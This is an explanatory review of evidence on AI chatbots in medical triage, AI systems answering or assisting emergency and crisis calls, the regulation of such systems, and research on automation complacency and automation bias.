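These findings do not show that ChatGPT Health reliably advises emergency care when it is needed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, and on those variants ChatGPT Health had missed one of four emergencies. Four cases are too few to tell whether it was worse than the other models.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

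A model may identify that a patient could be in danger and still advise against an emergency visit, because it gives heavy weight to avoiding unnecessary ones. To separate these two parts of the decision, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models how likely each patient in Ramaswamy's vignettes was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do.

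Suppose a missed emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, and the chance that the patient needs emergency care is *p*. Staying at home then has an expected harm of *p* × *r*, and going to hospital has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so going is better when *p* is greater than 1 / (1 + *r*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the model should send the patient only when an emergency is more likely than not. If missing an emergency is five times as bad, the threshold drops to about 17%, and at ten times it drops to about 9%. Two models could both give the woman with chest pain a 20% chance of needing emergency care but give her opposite advice because they weigh a missed emergency differently.

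The models that Yamin and colleagues tested were all good at ranking cases by how likely they were to be emergencies. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they would assign the higher probability to the emergency 95% to 99% of the time. But their advice differed widely. ChatGPT Health had advised going to hospital in 48% of the emergencies and about 10% of the other cases. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 advised it in 94% to 100% of the emergencies and 12% to 28% of the other cases.

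When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model on which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran at the time, to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. Caution about unnecessary visits therefore cannot fully explain the model's poor default performance. If it did, catching more emergencies would have led to more false alarms. The researchers could not reproduce ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer accessible. Their main comparison also relies on the same 64 asthma and DKA prompts.

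False alarms could matter more in everyday use than in these tests, where one case in nine was an emergency. If only ten of 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about symptoms have an emergency, the chatbot would send about 119 people to hospital unnecessarily at a false-alarm rate of 12%, and about 277 at 28%. The actual rates may be lower, since many everyday complaints are easier to judge than test cases written by doctors, but even a low rate would affect many people.

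### Psychiatric emergencies

Chatbots missed far fewer emergencies in a large test of psychiatric triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 112 written cases in March and April 2026, including cases of suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and confusion. The models under-triaged in 23 of 415 responses to emergency cases, or 5.5%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. The rate was 8.1% among cases that at least 75% of a panel of clinicians had called emergencies.

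Of the models' 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case required. The models did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, choosing the right level for only about 20% of them. Clinicians also agreed less about cases in the middle of the urgency range. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, which fits the trade-off that Yamin and colleagues describe.

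In the missed emergencies, the models often identified that the person was getting much worse or could no longer keep themselves safe, but still advised care within 24 to 48 hours on the grounds that the person was not actively suicidal or violent. They also reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers, so asking the chatbot how sure it was would not have warned the user.

The models still caught 96% of emergencies when Weilnhammer and colleagues asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead of a letter. But each model received every relevant fact in a single message, with a median length of 564 words. Someone in a psychiatric crisis is unlikely to write anything so complete. A person with mania or paranoia may not think they are ill, and may ask a chatbot for help with a grand plan or a supposed conspiracy.

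These results are much better than ChatGPT Health's 52%, but the tests used different illnesses and systems. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a test that gave OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool for clinicians, the same cases as ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and all of these errors occurred with prompts that gave only symptoms.

### Crisis alerts that did not appear

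ChatGPT Health could also display a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without findings such as test results, and ran each of the 14 versions in 16 variants. The banner appeared in only four of the versions, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

In one scenario, a 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the prompt gave only his symptoms and history, all 16 of ChatGPT Health's responses included a banner linking to a counsellor he could talk to straight away. None included it when the prompt added normal blood test results, although such results do not make a suicidal person safer. In both versions, ChatGPT Health advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

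The banner also appeared less reliably for patients who had thought of a suicide method than for one who had not. Three of the scenarios involved active suicidal thoughts with a method in mind, and only one of their six versions triggered the banner. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, a senior author of the study, points out that a person who describes exactly how they would harm themselves is in more immediate danger. Seven scenarios are too few to establish that the alerts generally appeared less often as the danger increased, but they are enough to show that nobody could have relied on the alerts in January 2026.

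### Results for newer models

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested chatbots in conditions closer to ordinary use. In July 2026, they put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through their public websites. The chatbots answered in their own words, and respiratory doctors marked the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Fifty of the questions described situations that called for immediate emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed for four of these (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash for eight (16%) and Grok 4.1 for 11 (22%).

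The researchers asked every question twice, in separate conversations about ten days apart. ChatGPT-5.5's answers were clinically consistent 94% of the time, Gemini's 89% and Grok's 85%. A patient normally gets only one of these answers. Bean and colleagues found an extreme inconsistency in 2024, when two participants sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

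An app could avoid some of the problems of free text by using a model that only estimates probabilities. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. The best model could decide whether about half of users had an emergency, at an error margin of 5%, using their basic details, main complaint and answers about warning signs. The other half would still need a full assessment. Bontrup concludes that such models could shorten symptom checks but should not replace existing triage software, because the best one chose the right category in only 72% of synthetic cases.

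OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, older models and physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians judged that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than either to miss a warning sign or fail to refer someone to care. In July, OpenAI added that every GPT-5.6 model did better than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its own test of difficult health tasks.

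Neither announcement reports how often ChatGPT sends people with emergencies to emergency care, or how often it sends people who don't need to go. OpenAI counts missed warning signs together with missed referrals of any kind, which could include failing to suggest a dermatologist. The company says it monitors health conversations for factual errors, and that the share of responses with a flagged error fell by 71% in two months. That drop doesn't show whether ChatGPT sends people to emergency care when they need it, because a response can be factually correct and still fail to tell someone to call an ambulance.

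### What people do with the advice

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or slightly more, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

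Newer chatbots have more medical knowledge, but their advice can still be hard to follow. In May 2026, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It first advised sitting down, sipping water and perhaps eating something. It then gave a long list of symptoms that would require a call to 911, a list of harmless causes, and several questions. The whole answer may have been correct, but a dizzy person would have had to read to the end and work out which part applied.

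Conditional advice has a similar drawback. In the second study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of the free-text answers made the recommendation for more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading or whether chest tightness had returned. Doctors often give conditional advice too, and the reviewing doctor considered most of the sampled answers safe. But such advice leaves the last step of triage to the patient, and a person with DKA may be too confused to measure their ketones and compare the result with a threshold. The benefit that OpenAI attributes to longer conversations depends on the patient coming back with the missing information.

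Bean's participants were also at home with an imaginary illness. They felt no pain or fear, did not have to explain themselves to their families, and would not have to pay for any care they chose. A frightened person might call an ambulance whatever the chatbot said, while someone who dreads hospitals might rely on a single reassuring sentence. None of these researchers tested conversations that lasted for months, as Winters says his did.

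Some evidence on real patients comes from research by Cotte and colleagues on an AI symptom checker, which Cheng (2026) summarises in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*. Cotte and colleagues looked at both the care patients intended to seek and the care they received, and found that using the checker reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of services. This kind of symptom checker leads users through an assessment, so they have less chance to leave out an important symptom than people who type freely into ChatGPT.

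OpenAI could probably find out what its users do after getting ChatGPT's advice, because some US users have connected medical records that include recent visits. With their permission, the company could check how many of the users who were advised to go to an emergency department did so, and how many of those who were reassured ended up there anyway.

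## AI that answers or assists emergency calls

People who call for help instead of asking a chatbot may still reach an AI system first, or speak to a call-taker who has AI software monitoring the call. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. "Evaluating" may mean little more than talking to a supplier, so the share of centres using AI on live calls is probably much lower.

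The risk to callers depends on the AI's role. In New Orleans it sometimes answers a 911 call before a person does, and a mistake there could keep a caller from reaching anyone. In Copenhagen and Seattle it has listened to calls and prompted the dispatcher, who still decides what to do. Many American counties have put it on a separate non-emergency line, where the main danger is that someone calls that line by mistake with an emergency and the AI fails to detect it.

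### The New Orleans system

In August 2026, national news outlets reported that New Orleans was replacing its 911 dispatchers with AI. The story came from a Shreveport Times article, *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026), whose full headline added "instead of a human". The article explained that the AI passed callers with other problems to a person, but it left out the conditions that keep most callers from reaching the AI. The newspaper later apologised and changed the headline, according to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026). By then, worried residents had been calling city council members and the mayor's office, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

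The district, which runs the city's 911 centre, has used the AI since autumn 2023, and only for car crashes. Its director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that nearly every crash brings 20 or more calls. Call-takers cannot see what a waiting call is about, so someone reporting a heart attack can end up behind all of them. The AI steps in only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within 200 metres of a crash that responders already know about. The Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out what happens then:

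1. The AI tells the caller that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location.
2. If the caller says anything other than yes, in any language, the call goes back to the queue for a person.
3. If the caller says yes, the AI replies that 911 already knows about the crash. It asks anyone who was involved or has more information to stay on the line for a person, and says that others may hang up.

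Fox News reports that the AI cannot end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is, and that it is not a large language model. Fasold says 90% of 911 calls go to a human.

Suppose the woman with chest pain lives 150 metres from a crash and calls 911 when all the call-takers are busy. The AI asks whether she is calling about the crash. She says no and returns to the queue, having lost a few seconds. But if a dozen drivers ahead of her have said yes and hung up, she will probably reach a person sooner than she would have without the AI, provided she keeps her place in the queue.

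### How a caller could be misrouted

Mistaking a new emergency for a duplicate report is much more dangerous than failing to spot a duplicate. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), the former helicopter paramedic Stephen Wood recalls treating a badly injured person when a call came in about a similar injury nearby. Dispatchers first assumed it was the same incident. Then someone wondered why anyone would call 20 minutes later, when helicopters were already circling, and they discovered that the call was about a different crash.

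In New Orleans, a driver who sees a second crash a block from the first could easily confirm the first crash by mistake, hear that 911 knows about it, and hang up. Centres normally call back people who hang up while waiting, but Fasold told Audacy that a call no longer counts as abandoned once the caller has confirmed the known crash, so staff do not have to ring back. The centre keeps a recording, but nobody needs to listen to it at the time. A caller who correctly confirms the crash could still leave out something important, such as smoke now coming from one of the cars, because they assume 911 already knows.

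On 1 January 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street. The system's AI agent answered the first two 911 calls and then routed them to a person, and the centre had the attack classified as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds, according to GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. Under the district's published rules, the AI should answer only after someone has reported a crash, so either there was an earlier report from another source or the system worked differently that night. The callers did reach a person, but "Are you calling about the accident?" is a hard question for someone who has just watched a truck hit dozens of people.

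The district says it reviewed every call the AI handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. Carbyne, which makes the system, reports that the system triaged more than 3,500 events in a 90-day period. If the review covered about that many calls and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200. The most worrying error would also be hard to find in a review, because a caller who says "yes, thank you" about the wrong crash sounds just like one who was right.

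Human call-takers can make the same mistake, as they did in Wood's story, although a conversation gives them more chances to correct it. The AI answers only when callers would otherwise have to wait. Fasold estimates that it saves call-takers at least two hours a day at a centre with about 40% fewer staff than it should have. Carbyne, which sells the system, says that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds faster on average. If that figure is even roughly right, the system may well do more good than harm for people with other emergencies.

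### Emergencies on the non-emergency line

Fasold is more relaxed about AI on 311, the city's number for non-emergency services. He told Axios that an error there is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". But some people call 311 with emergencies, and an error on one of those calls could be more than an inconvenience.

The best figures come from Snohomish County, Washington, where a voice system called Ava, made by the Seattle company Aurelian, has answered the non-emergency line since late 2024. It started on the day of a severe storm, and the line received roughly 2,500 calls in the first 48 hours. Ava flagged 149 of them, about 6%, as possible emergencies and transferred them to dispatchers, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One of the flagged calls came from a woman whose husband, who had a health condition, was trapped in a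 chair lift between floors.

The 6% figure comes from a storm, so it is probably higher than usual. The county has not said how many of the 149 were real emergencies or how many other emergencies Ava missed. If all 149 were real and Ava caught 95% of emergencies, it missed about eight people in two days.

Less evidence is available about other services. Salesforce, which supplies an AI agent to Thames Valley Police in England, says the agent has identified at least one high-harm offence every day since launch and passed it to a human operator. In Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*, Aurelian's co-founder Max Keenan describes a power cut that led about 600 people to call one non-emergency line within two hours. One of them needed help with a lifesaving medical device. A person answering the calls in order might have taken a long time to reach that caller.

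Most centres count the calls their staff no longer have to take. Within weeks, the San Diego sheriff's system was keeping nearly 20% of non-emergency calls away from dispatchers, according to GovTech's *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* reports that an automated system in Arlington County, Virginia, redirected an average of 285 calls a day between May 2024 and February 2025. The Arlington system matches what callers say against known topics, asks a yes-or-no question to confirm, texts them a link and disconnects. Callers are told at the start to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency, and they can ask for a person at several points.

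Kane also reports that the county took 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. The AI may not have caused the whole drop, because the county had also hired a company to handle notifications about towed cars. Those notifications accounted for more than 19,000 calls in 2022, so outsourcing them could explain a drop of over 9,000 in six months.

### How quickly emergencies reach a person

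Snohomish County's transfers were "immediate", but neither the county nor Aurelian has said how long they took. In the Tri-Cities area of Washington state, the target is to answer within 10 to 15 seconds (Grand, *Tri-Cities Put AI on Their Fire Dispatch Line*). That measures how soon a caller hears a voice, which may be well before anyone realises there is an emergency. In Volusia County, Florida, a caller first reported a crash without injuries, and Ava transferred the call only when a passenger mentioned chest pains (ClickOrlando, 2025). When FOX 13 tested the Snohomish line with a call about a parked car, the call took about three minutes, so a symptom mentioned late in a similar call could delay the transfer by much of that time.

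The way Ava transfers callers to a person also varies by county. In Clark County, Washington, Ava passes the details it has gathered to the call-taker along with the call, so the caller does not have to start again, according to CRESA's *Meet AVA*. In Kitsap County, Ava asks the caller either to stay on the line for a dispatcher or to hang up and place a new call to 911, according to KIRO 7 (2026).

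These delays may still be shorter than what callers faced before. Keenan says waits on non-emergency lines can reach 40 minutes. He thought of Ava after a hair salon owner told him she had given up on the non-emergency line and called 911 about a traffic problem. If people with minor problems call 911 because non-emergency lines are slow, answering those lines quickly could help 911 callers too.

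These systems depend on the AI recognising an emergency. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, Ava checks calls for words such as "injuries", "weapons" and "crash", according to Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin*. Many people in danger never use such words. The Tri-Cities system also transfers callers who sound frustrated or anxious, which should help if the detection works.

One study gives some reason to doubt that AI can handle emergency calls reliably. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four leading voice systems play a 911 dispatcher calling back after a dropped call. The caller, a synthetic voice, cried throughout but insisted that nothing was wrong. The researchers' standard was guidance from the US National Emergency Number Association, which calls for sending someone to check. All four systems instead ended the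 call as if it were routine in all five attempts. When asked directly, three of the four could reliably tell that the caller sounded distressed.

The researchers then told the systems to pay attention to how the caller sounded and not to act on the words alone. Only one of the 20 calls under this stricter instruction stayed open. The researchers tested each system on only a few calls in each condition and did not test Ava, so a product built for dispatch centres could do better. But the results suggest that adding this instruction is unlikely to be enough.

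### Prompting the dispatcher in Copenhagen

The best evidence on AI that listens to emergency calls and prompts dispatchers comes from a randomised trial that ended in 2019, well before today's language models. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model on calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service. In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, so the dispatcher needs to recognise it quickly and get the caller to start CPR. The model estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second and could display an alert on the dispatcher's screen.

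By itself, the model identified 85.0% of 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers identified 77.5%. It also raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of the calls it flagged were cardiac arrests, compared with 55.8% of those dispatchers flagged.

In the trial, a computer showed or hid each alert at random. The main analysis covered the 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the model flagged and that met the trial's other criteria.

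| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The alerts appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest, yet dispatchers who saw them were no faster at recognising it. In 22 calls, dispatchers had a correct alert on the screen and still did not recognise the arrest.

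The dispatchers seem to have trusted the machine too little, which is the opposite of automation complacency. Their caution is understandable, since more than four in five alerts were false. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have trained the dispatchers more, and they call for a model with fewer false alarms. Following every alert would have meant sending out 2.7% more ambulances, which a city might accept for a chance to save more lives.

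The trial could easily have missed a gain of a few percentage points, which would matter to patients, so it does not show that such alerts are useless. The researchers planned it to detect an improvement of ten points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these cases, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published numbers puts the effect of the alerts between about two points worse and seven points better.

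Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since 2021. Only two were randomised trials, and these showed no consistent improvement in dispatch. Eleven developed models and tested them on past data, but none of these checked its model on independent data from elsewhere.

### Prompts to send fewer ambulances in Seattle

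In Copenhagen, the alerts were prompts to send more help. Seattle's fire department has used AI prompts since December 2023 to suggest which 911 callers could go to a nurse line in Texas instead of getting an ambulance straight away. The Danish company Corti supplies the AI, which listens to all 911 medical calls. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the number of calls sent to the nurse line rose by 32%. Corti had earlier announced a 50% increase.

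The dispatcher makes the final decision, and the department does not penalise those who ignore a prompt. The increase still suggests that the prompts change decisions, although there was no control group and other things may have changed too. Following a prompt is easier when it agrees with the protocol and frees an ambulance than when it means sending an emergency crew to what will usually be a false alarm.

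If the extra calls were for minor problems, ambulances are now available for people who need them more. But the nurse line is exempt from the city's usual standards for ambulance response times, and callers who turn out to need an ambulance may wait for hours. In 2022, before the AI prompts began, a retired woman, Pamela Hogan, waited more than ten hours after a dispatcher sent her to the nurse line, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate is suing.

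The city does not track these waits, and the department has no figures on whether the AI has improved outcomes for callers. The department could compare later hospital visits and deaths among callers whom dispatchers sent to the nurse line before the prompts began with those among callers sent afterward. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a researcher on the Copenhagen trial, said in 2025 that the next step was to use the AI for more serious calls.

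AI can also influence a call-taker who never sees a prompt. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a 911 centre in a city of 900,000 people that uses automatic translation for text messages. It reports that the supplier had given staff no data on how well the translation worked, nobody was evaluating it, and no human translator checked the results. A call-taker who cannot read the original message cannot tell if the translation has left out a weapon or an address.

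### A crisis line where counsellors control every message

On a crisis line, AI can go further and draft the counsellor's replies. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI assistant on an Indian crisis line that people contact through WhatsApp. The line introduced the assistant in March 2025 and made it available to more than 200 counsellors. A counsellor can ask for a draft at any point, and it reaches the client only if the counsellor sends it, with or without edits.

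Of the 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 98% found the assistant helpful, 80% said it made them more efficient and 79% said it reduced stress. Some said it reminded them to be empathetic or caught details they had missed, such as the absence of a client's husband. All 56 had used the assistant for at least a month, so the survey left out counsellors who had tried it briefly and given up.

Counsellors had control over every message but did not rewrite them all. The researchers examined 94,209 messages from 108 counsellors and found substantial edits in 27,778 (29.5%). The other 70.5% included both AI drafts that counsellors had rejected and drafts they had sent almost unchanged, so that figure doesn't show how often a client received what was essentially the AI's reply.

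Counsellors removed a question in 55% of the edited messages and expressions of empathy in a third of them. Some removed questions early in a conversation to build trust and let the client lead, which may be good counselling. But counsellors also use questions to find out whether someone is in immediate danger, so it would be useful to know which ones they removed.

Respondents were divided on suicide and self-harm, the most dangerous cases. About 20% said the assistant was most helpful there, while 14% said it was least helpful. Among counsellors with under six months' experience, 45% thought it helped to keep clients safe, compared with at least 75% in each group with more experience. One newer counsellor said that in a high-risk case they could write a better reply themselves than they would get by waiting for a draft.

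Another counsellor worried about not developing the skills needed for phone calls, where there is no draft to read. About 70% of respondents thought the assistant had improved their skills, but people do not always judge their own skills accurately, and the researchers did not test how well counsellors managed without the assistant.

Clients may also leave if they think they are talking to a machine. Even in conversations without AI help, the share of clients who suspected they were talking to AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Earlier research on the same line found that about a fifth of those who suspected AI said they would prefer a human. An assistant that makes replies faster and more polished could add to this suspicion, and some counsellors used the assistant less after clients questioned them.

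Pham and colleagues did not measure what happened to clients. Earlier work on the line found that counsellors using the assistant did better on 23 measures of counselling quality. If the assistant also lets counsellors help more people at once, waiting times could fall, but each client might get less of a counsellor's attention.

### Rules for AI in emergency calls

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, fire or medical services, set dispatch priorities, or triage emergency patients. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and override the system's recommendations.

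A system like Copenhagen's or Seattle's would fit this description well. New Orleans' system is harder to classify because the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

The United States has little national policy on AI in emergency response, according to GovTech. Neither Fasold nor two computer scientists at Tulane University knew of any city policy in New Orleans. The centre does not explicitly tell callers that they are talking to an AI, though the voice is obviously not human. Seattle has not assessed its fire department's AI under the city ordinance that requires a review of surveillance technology. The department used the AI on live calls for more than two years without telling callers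 or the public, and confirmed this only after The Seattle Times had asked about it for two months.

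## Automation complacency and why people stop checking a reliable machine

The EU's AI Act expects the people who oversee an emergency system to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help them much. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They also found that simple practice does not eliminate complacency, the habit of checking a machine less once it has proved reliable.

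### The flight-simulation experiments

Aviation experts had written about pilot complacency for years before Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they describe as the first evidence of its effect on performance. Their paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, covers two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), appears to describe the first of these experiments, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

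The participants did three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep the right amount of fuel in two tanks, and watched four gauges that software also monitored. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge drifted out of range. Usually the software detected the fault, showed a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

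For half of the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some, and nine of 16 for others. For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly, but in every later block the group with varying reliability did better. After the fourth block, that group was catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed. Parasuraman and Manzey give average detection rates of 82% with varying reliability and 33% with constant reliability.

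The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, so participants had to catch every fault themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group, although the two had performed about equally well when they did the task by hand in training.

The level of reliability made surprisingly little difference, as people whose software missed seven faults in every block did about as badly as people whose software missed two. Each of these subgroups had only six members, though, so the researchers could easily have overlooked a real difference. They had expected consistency to matter because the psychologist Ellen Langer had proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

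Parasuraman and colleagues also had people watch the gauges with nothing else to do. These participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. So people could monitor the software well, but they stopped doing so when they had other work.

### How attention drifts away

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency mainly through attention. A hospital nurse, for example, might have more work than she can comfortably manage. She has to give out medicines, admit new patients and talk to relatives, and nobody else will do it for her. The monitor seems to work without her attention, so she checks it less and spends the time on her other tasks.

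When a nurse skips a check, the monitor is almost always right, the patient is fine, and she gets more done. After a few hundred uneventful shifts, checking less often has become a habit. A failure could correct it, but failures are rare, and she may not notice a minor one because she is no longer looking. On this account, she has learned where her attention is most useful from experience that includes very few failures. She need not be lazy or even especially trusting for this to happen.

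Aviation incidents fit this explanation fairly well. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents, in which failure to monitor was the leading problem. The most common reason was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. Gawron's example is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the plane had begun to descend.

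Some people are more susceptible to complacency than others. In an experiment that Gawron summarises, 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation and then did tasks like those in the 1993 experiments. Students who scored high for "complacency potential" were worse at monitoring the automated system, but they were also worse at the tracking task, which they did by hand, and more prone to boredom. The questionnaire may therefore partly measure how well people concentrate in general.

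Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. In another experiment in Gawron's review, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. Practice alone does not help, probably because someone who practises with a machine that is nearly always right mostly learns to trust it.

### Errors of omission and errors of commission

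Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine has not alerted them, as when a nurse does not respond to a grey, sweating patient because the alarm is silent. In an error of commission, people follow the machine's bad advice, as when a doctor gives up a correct diagnosis after reading a chatbot's suggestion.

To avoid an omission, the nurse needs a reason to look at the patient while the monitor is quiet, but the doctor is already looking at the chatbot's advice and needs a way to tell when it is wrong. Adding a second person may not solve either problem, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

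A chatbot can cause both errors with the same reply. Suppose the woman with chest pain reads that she probably has indigestion and should try an antacid. She takes the antacid and doesn't call 911, partly because the reply never mentioned it. If she is having a heart attack, taking the antacid is an error of commission and not calling is an error of omission. Many people would assume that a call was unnecessary because the reply didn't mention one, although the reply may not reflect any assessment of whether a call was needed.

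### When a better machine leaves more emergencies missed

Suppose a machine misses a share *m* of emergencies, and the person checking it catches a share *c* of the emergencies it misses. Together they miss a share *m*(1 − *c*) of all emergencies. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A hospital has a monitor that catches 90% of emergencies. Its nurses don't entirely trust it, so they check patients often and catch 70% of the emergencies it misses. Together they miss 10% × 30%, or 3%. The hospital then buys a monitor that catches 95%. The nurses come to rely on it and now catch only 30% of what it misses, so together they miss 5% × 70%, or 3.5%. The new monitor misses half as many emergencies as the old one, but the hospital now misses 35 out of 1,000 instead of 30. To match the old result, the nurses would have to catch 40% of the emergencies the new monitor misses.

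In the flight simulation, the more reliable of the two constant settings missed 12.5% of faults. If people caught 33% of these, about 8% of all faults went uncorrected. The varying software missed 28% on average, but people caught 82% of those, which left about 5%. The varying software was therefore part of the safer combination, even though it missed more than twice as many faults. This rough calculation assumes that the 33% average across the constant settings holds for the more reliable one, which is reasonable because the two constant subgroups did not differ significantly.

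*c* can be low even when people are paying attention, because it covers only the emergencies the machine missed, and these may be hard for anyone to spot. If a monitor misses a heart attack because the signs are faint, an alert nurse may miss it too.

Measuring *c* once and treating it as fixed would also be a mistake. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, criticise the widespread habit of viewing people as components of work systems. Unlike a component, whose failure rate stays much the same when the part next to it is improved, nurses change how they work when they get a better monitor. A hospital that combined the new monitor's 5% with the nurses' old 70% would expect to miss 1.5% of emergencies, less than half the true figure.

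### Whether complacency explains anything

Some researchers doubt that complacency is a useful concept. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that it is a label people apply after something has gone wrong. An investigator sees that a pilot failed to notice a fault, calls the pilot complacent, and then offers complacency as the reason the pilot failed to notice. This reasoning is circular, and no evidence could prove it wrong.

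NASA's aviation incident reporting system defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". People tend to apply this label in hindsight. After a crash, the crew's assumption was obviously unjustified, but nobody called them complacent when they made the same assumption on the thousand earlier flights and it was correct.

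Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this and related criticism in 2008. They argued that researchers can measure trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from performance. Their defence supports the concept of complacency only indirectly, since it covered these other concepts.

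The 1992 report gives a better answer, although parts of it could also support the critics. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel tanks because software would monitor the gauges. To be sure of catching every failure, a participant would have had to look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds, or 60 times in each block. With the more reliable software, those 60 looks would have caught two faults, so it is hard to blame participants for looking less often.

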